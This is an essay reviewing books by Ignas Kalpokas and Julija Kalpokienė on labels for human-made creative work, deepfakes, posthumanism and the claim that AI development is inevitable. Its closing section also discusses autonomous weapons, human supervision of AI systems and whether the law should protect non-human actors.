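Julija Kalpokienė, Kalpokas's most regular co-author, is a lawyer who teaches technology law, intellectual property and AI at VMU. Her doctorate was about legal ways to encourage human creativity in the age of AI. Kalpokas's own books leave open which laws might control platforms and who should be responsible for the harm platforms cause, and she works on the practical side of these questions.

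### A label for human work

Kalpokienė began her doctoral research in 2020, when, as she remembers it, few people thought AI threatened human creativity. That changed after the image generator Dall-E and the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 interview with the Lithuanian news site Alkas.lt, she said AI makes it harder to earn a living from creative work, because people who need music or pictures can now generate them instead of buying them from professional artists. She did not expect AI to push people out of work altogether, and advised those worried about their jobs to learn how the tools work and where they fail.

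One of her proposals is a label confirming that a human author made a work without AI. Listeners usually can't tell from a song how it was made, so those who would pay more for human music can't act on that preference. A label they could trust would let them do so. Kalpokienė admits that such a label is difficult to achieve, since detection tools make mistakes and, as they improve, AI output also becomes harder to detect.

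She worries that a country that regulates AI too quickly and strictly may become less competitive than countries with looser rules, but that one that waits may allow harm to human rights or growing inequality. National rules may also achieve little, because the technology crosses borders. In the interview, she suggested weighing the dangers, the opportunities and the available legal tools before acting, which is sensible but doesn't tell a government when it has waited long enough. A country could introduce the label early without slowing down its AI companies, because the label forbids nothing. It is a nudge, a technique that Kalpokas criticises when platforms use it, although a public label works openly.

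Kalpokienė's *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the label with other options. Routledge published the short book in June 2024 and a paperback in May 2026. She argues that copyright, state funding and tax regimes are inadequate incentives for human creativity now that AI can produce texts, images and music. According to the Lithuanian summary in Vytautas Magnus University's *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas*, she means financial incentives in particular. She then considers subsidies for human authors, support for human creativity as part of companies' social responsibility, and designations for human work backed by stronger consumer protection.

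### Deepfakes since 2022

Springer published their first joint book, the 87-page *Deepfakes* (Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, 2022), in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė object to the alarmism they find in news reports and academic articles. They first examine how susceptible people are to manipulation, then discuss actual and likely uses of deepfakes against that background. They also cover creative uses in film, advertising and painting, existing and planned regulation, and posthumanist ideas about the technology.

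*Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of the British public by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, gives some support to the charge of alarmism. On average, 15% of people reported exposure to harmful deepfakes, while 90% were concerned, according to the survey's subtitle. But the fear may still be reasonable, because most respondents were not confident that they could detect a deepfake, and someone who has been fooled by one cannot report having seen it.

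Researchers have also speculated a good deal about what deepfakes might do to society, according to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence. The review cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so. Those results concern detection, though, and a viewer who takes a deepfake for a real video may still not change their vote because of it. Conversely, if Kalpokas is right that audiences join in with stories they enjoy, a deepfake could spread widely among people who suspect it is fake.

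The political threat is less hypothetical than it was when the book appeared. In *Risks and Challenges of Deepfakes in National and European Parliament Elections*, Ilijevski and Nenovski describe deepfakes as increasingly a tool for influencing voters, and as particularly important in the 2024 elections. The book's caution about manipulation still seems justified, because the use of deepfakes in campaigns does not show that they change votes.

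Its approach is less helpful with crime. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* lists extortion, fraud, sexual offences and defamation among the activities that deepfakes make easier. Some of these crimes can succeed without deceiving the public. A blackmailer with a fake sexual image needs only a victim who is afraid of others seeing it, even though the victim knows it is fake. A study that starts from people's susceptibility to manipulation can easily underestimate this kind of harm. The review also warns that courts may accept fake evidence or dismiss authentic evidence as fake.

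The same review reports growing legitimate use in entertainment, art, education and gaming, which supports the authors' more hopeful judgement about creative uses. The technology has since advanced so far that a single written prompt can produce an entire video, and the public can buy tools that do this.

The book's survey of present and forthcoming legislation is also out of date, because Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers both sexually explicit and political deepfakes, dates from 2023. Sánchez Galera, Caltagirone and Tonello find in *Governing Deepfakes* that the legal frameworks protecting people from AI-generated content still often conflict.

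### Two editors with different starting points

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė next edited *Intelligent and Autonomous*, a collection on the mismatch between human values and the values built into technology. Brill published it in September 2023, with contributors from law, politics, philosophy and communication studies. The publisher describes the collection as resisting "any deceptively straightforward synthesis", which is in keeping with the method of Kalpokas's thesis.

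He wrote the first of the ten chapters and she wrote the last. The Ukrainian philosopher Nataliia Boychenko summarises both in her review of the book, *Розумні та автономні* (2024). Kalpokas begins with the posthumanist criticism that anthropocentrism is violent and exploitative. He then describes how data and algorithms have changed everyday life, and concludes that people living together are already becoming posthuman by default. In his view, technology is taking over the role of the rational, independent being that humans used to claim for themselves, while people come to seem weak and in need of guidance. A driver who trusts her navigation system over a road sign would be a small example.

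Kalpokienė's chapter is about the gap between calls for ethical AI and the law. She warns of "ethics washing", in which companies make ethical declarations to avoid real control. She wants transparency, accountability and human rights to remain central to any regulation, and calls for a global discussion of the rules among governments, companies and civil society.

The two chapters are hard to reconcile, since Kalpokienė relies on the human rights that Kalpokas had given up as a standard in 2019. Her position is more useful in practice, because someone treated unfairly by an automated system can take a rights claim to court. His chapter better explains why that person might not think to complain, having learned to trust the system's judgement over their own.

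Some of the other chapters supply what the editors' own work lacks. Anam Kuraishi, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, analyses 1,205 newspaper articles about elections in Pakistan and identifies a sense of lack, a fantasy and emotional colouring as the main elements of post-truth discourse. She draws on Jacques Lacan, as Kalpokas does in one of his articles, but applies the theory to a large body of evidence, which he seldom does. Jan De Bruyne, a law professor in Leuven, examines how third parties might certify high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. A label for human-made work would need similar certifiers.

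Boychenko calls the collection a deep study and mostly summarises it chapter by chapter. Her main addition to Kalpokas's chapter is that scholars have long written about the posthuman. She cites the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who argued in 1999 that the posthuman marks the end of only one conception of the human, which had applied at best to people with the wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as autonomous. This reminder is fair, and it also helps Kalpokas, because if only a privileged minority ever had such independence, most people have less to lose from the change he describes than his account of substitution implies.

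### The case against inevitable progress

*Societies at an AI Crossroads* came out on 10 November 2025 and is the broadest of the joint books. In it, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė challenge the increasingly common belief that AI will develop along a single path and that this path is progress. Kalpokas summed up the point as "AI is always a decision" when VMU announced the book.

According to Vytautas Magnus University's announcement, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė reject both the belief that technological development is natural and the belief that it is good in itself. Someone can hold one belief without the other, for example by thinking that AI will certainly replace most translators and that this will be a great loss. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė argue that intellectual, political and economic assumptions guide decisions about AI, and that talk of inevitability hides these assumptions.

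Kalpokas argued in his doctoral thesis that every political order needs to look natural. A belief in inevitable progress could make an order built around AI look that way. His practical advice has changed, however, and he now wants people to see through the belief.

In each of several fields, the authors compare the dominant view of the future, which usually equates technology with progress, with critical alternatives. They begin with education, under the heading "Solutionist Imaginaries". Critics use "solutionism" for the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. For example, a school that keeps losing teachers might buy an AI tutor without asking why they leave. Chapters on creativity, digital heritage and "AI persons" follow. The next chapter moves from a future without work to transhumanist hopes of improving the human body. The last chapter before the conclusion, "AI and Entitlement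 to Violence", covers robot wars and the colonisation of space.

Three conflicts recur across these fields: between maximising efficiency and protecting plurality, between treating whatever technology makes possible as obligatory and first asking whether it is desirable, and between moral blindness and care. The first is the most useful, because efficiency and plurality are both worth having and a society may have to give up some of one for the other. A single AI system for every school might cost less and teach reading well, but it would leave less room for different ways of teaching. The third is hardly a conflict of values, since nobody defends moral blindness, and framing it as one gives the authors' own side an unnecessary advantage.

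Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, made much the same case against inevitability on a Carnegie Council podcast. She argued that technology reflects human decisions about what to build and who benefits, rather than simply happening to people. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė extend the argument by looking for those decisions in a range of fields, from schools to outer space.

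Kalpokas and Kalpokienė mainly recommend a way of deciding. They want readers to examine the assumptions behind each proposal and take an active part in choosing, and policymakers to recognise that regulation involves choices about values. But in 2019 Kalpokas had described how personalised media leave people with little common ground, and such people may not be able to choose their future together even when they know the options.

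### A library and an illustrator

The authors' interests overlap most in creativity, and an invented example shows how efficiency conflicts with plurality there. A city library wants pictures for a collection of local folk tales. It could hire an illustrator for several months or generate the pictures in an afternoon for almost nothing. Its budget is small and children like the generated pictures, so it uses those.

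That is a reasonable decision, but other libraries and publishers have the same reasons to make it. Illustrators lose the small commissions on which beginners learn, and many give up. Ten years later the library has money for an illustrator and can't find one. People may then say that the profession was bound to disappear, although it disappeared through hundreds of separate decisions that nobody considered together. This is the most persuasive reading of the claim that AI is always a decision.

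Kalpokienė's legal options would affect the illustrator in different ways. Copyright would let her stop others from copying her drawings, but it would not protect her from a machine that makes different drawings more cheaply. A subsidy would pay her directly, as long as the authorities could check that she didn't use a generator herself. It could also keep a skill alive even when most buyers are indifferent. Companies could sponsor human artists as part of their social responsibility, but they might stop in a bad year. A label would let parents who cared about human illustration find and buy it, but unlike a subsidy, it would work only if there were enough of those parents.

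A deeper objection is that the label, by dividing human work from machine work, may repeat the myth of the solitary author. In *Authorship After Generative AI*, Uebel and Hamamra (2026) argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which this myth conceals. The illustrator learned by copying older artists, and her drawing software corrects her lines, so her work may not be purely her own. Kalpokas can hardly dismiss this objection, because he also holds that people and technology act together.

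The label can still be defended against the objection if it certifies only that the illustrator made the drawings by a process that keeps certain skills in use, not that she worked alone. Certifiers could ask for sketches and drafts instead of relying on detection software, much as inspectors of organic food visit the farm. They would still have to decide how much automatic correction to allow, and any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the law often sets arbitrary limits. Kalpokienė's own defence of regulation in Alkas.lt rests on skills. She said that a human creator might not be competitive in future, but that society might still see value in having one.

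She also accepted that a society might decide, after proper discussion of the dangers and opportunities, that it no longer needs human creativity and can leave the work to AI. This is consistent with the later book, in which it matters that people make the choice, as well as what they choose. But giving up human creativity by mistake would be more serious than keeping it unnecessarily. A city can stop paying illustrators it doesn't need, but if it lets the skill die out, it may have nobody left to teach it.

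### Risk, war and human control

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė treat AI risk mostly as a question of what societies allow people to do with the technology. The publisher's abstract for *Societies at an AI Crossroads* describes a danger that people will give up control by accepting each new use of AI as inevitable. It does not mention the possibility that advanced systems might escape human control. The book's chapter headings include war and AI persons, but no chapter is devoted to technical AI safety, the work of making advanced systems behave as their developers intend.

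Kalpokas's 2023 chapter complicates this view. According to Boychenko's summary, he describes AI as an autonomous agent that can adapt and make decisions, rather than just an instrument. If so, a system will make some decisions itself after a society adopts it, so people would need ways to supervise it and switch it off, as well as a proper debate before adopting it.

War is the clearest case. In the same collection, Marco Marsili warns that machine learning will allow autonomous robots to make lethal decisions about people, further dehumanising war. He wants lawyers to work on the problem with ethicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists. A government could make the kind of deliberate choice that Kalpokas and Kalpokienė ask for and decide never to let a weapon choose its own targets, but its generals would object that an enemy might decide otherwise.

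That reply is the most serious difficulty for the case against inevitability, and Ilona Poseliuzhna, another contributor to their collection, provides material for it. Poseliuzhna argues that competition between the United States and China over AI could undermine privacy, intellectual property and free markets, even though the United States is trying to balance ethics with progress. Kalpokienė made a similar point about countries that regulate too early. Every participant in a race makes decisions, but none can end it alone, so the outcome can feel inevitable to each even though together they could change it. The book's argument is therefore strongest where a city or country can act without much fear of rivals, as with schools and libraries. For weapons and the most advanced AI systems, countries would have to choose together, which may be why Kalpokienė's 2023 chapter ends with a call for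 global dialogue.

Scholars also disagree about whom regulation should protect. In 2023 Kalpokienė described the EU's proposed AI Act as an attempt to set human-centred and ethical rules. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) argues that European law should move beyond the division between humans and machines and extend protection to non-human actors and the environment. He thinks this would protect human values more fully rather than replace them. Protecting the environment is easy to defend, since a data centre that drains a river harms people downstream as well as wildlife. Protecting machines is riskier, because a company could present its own interests as those of its software.
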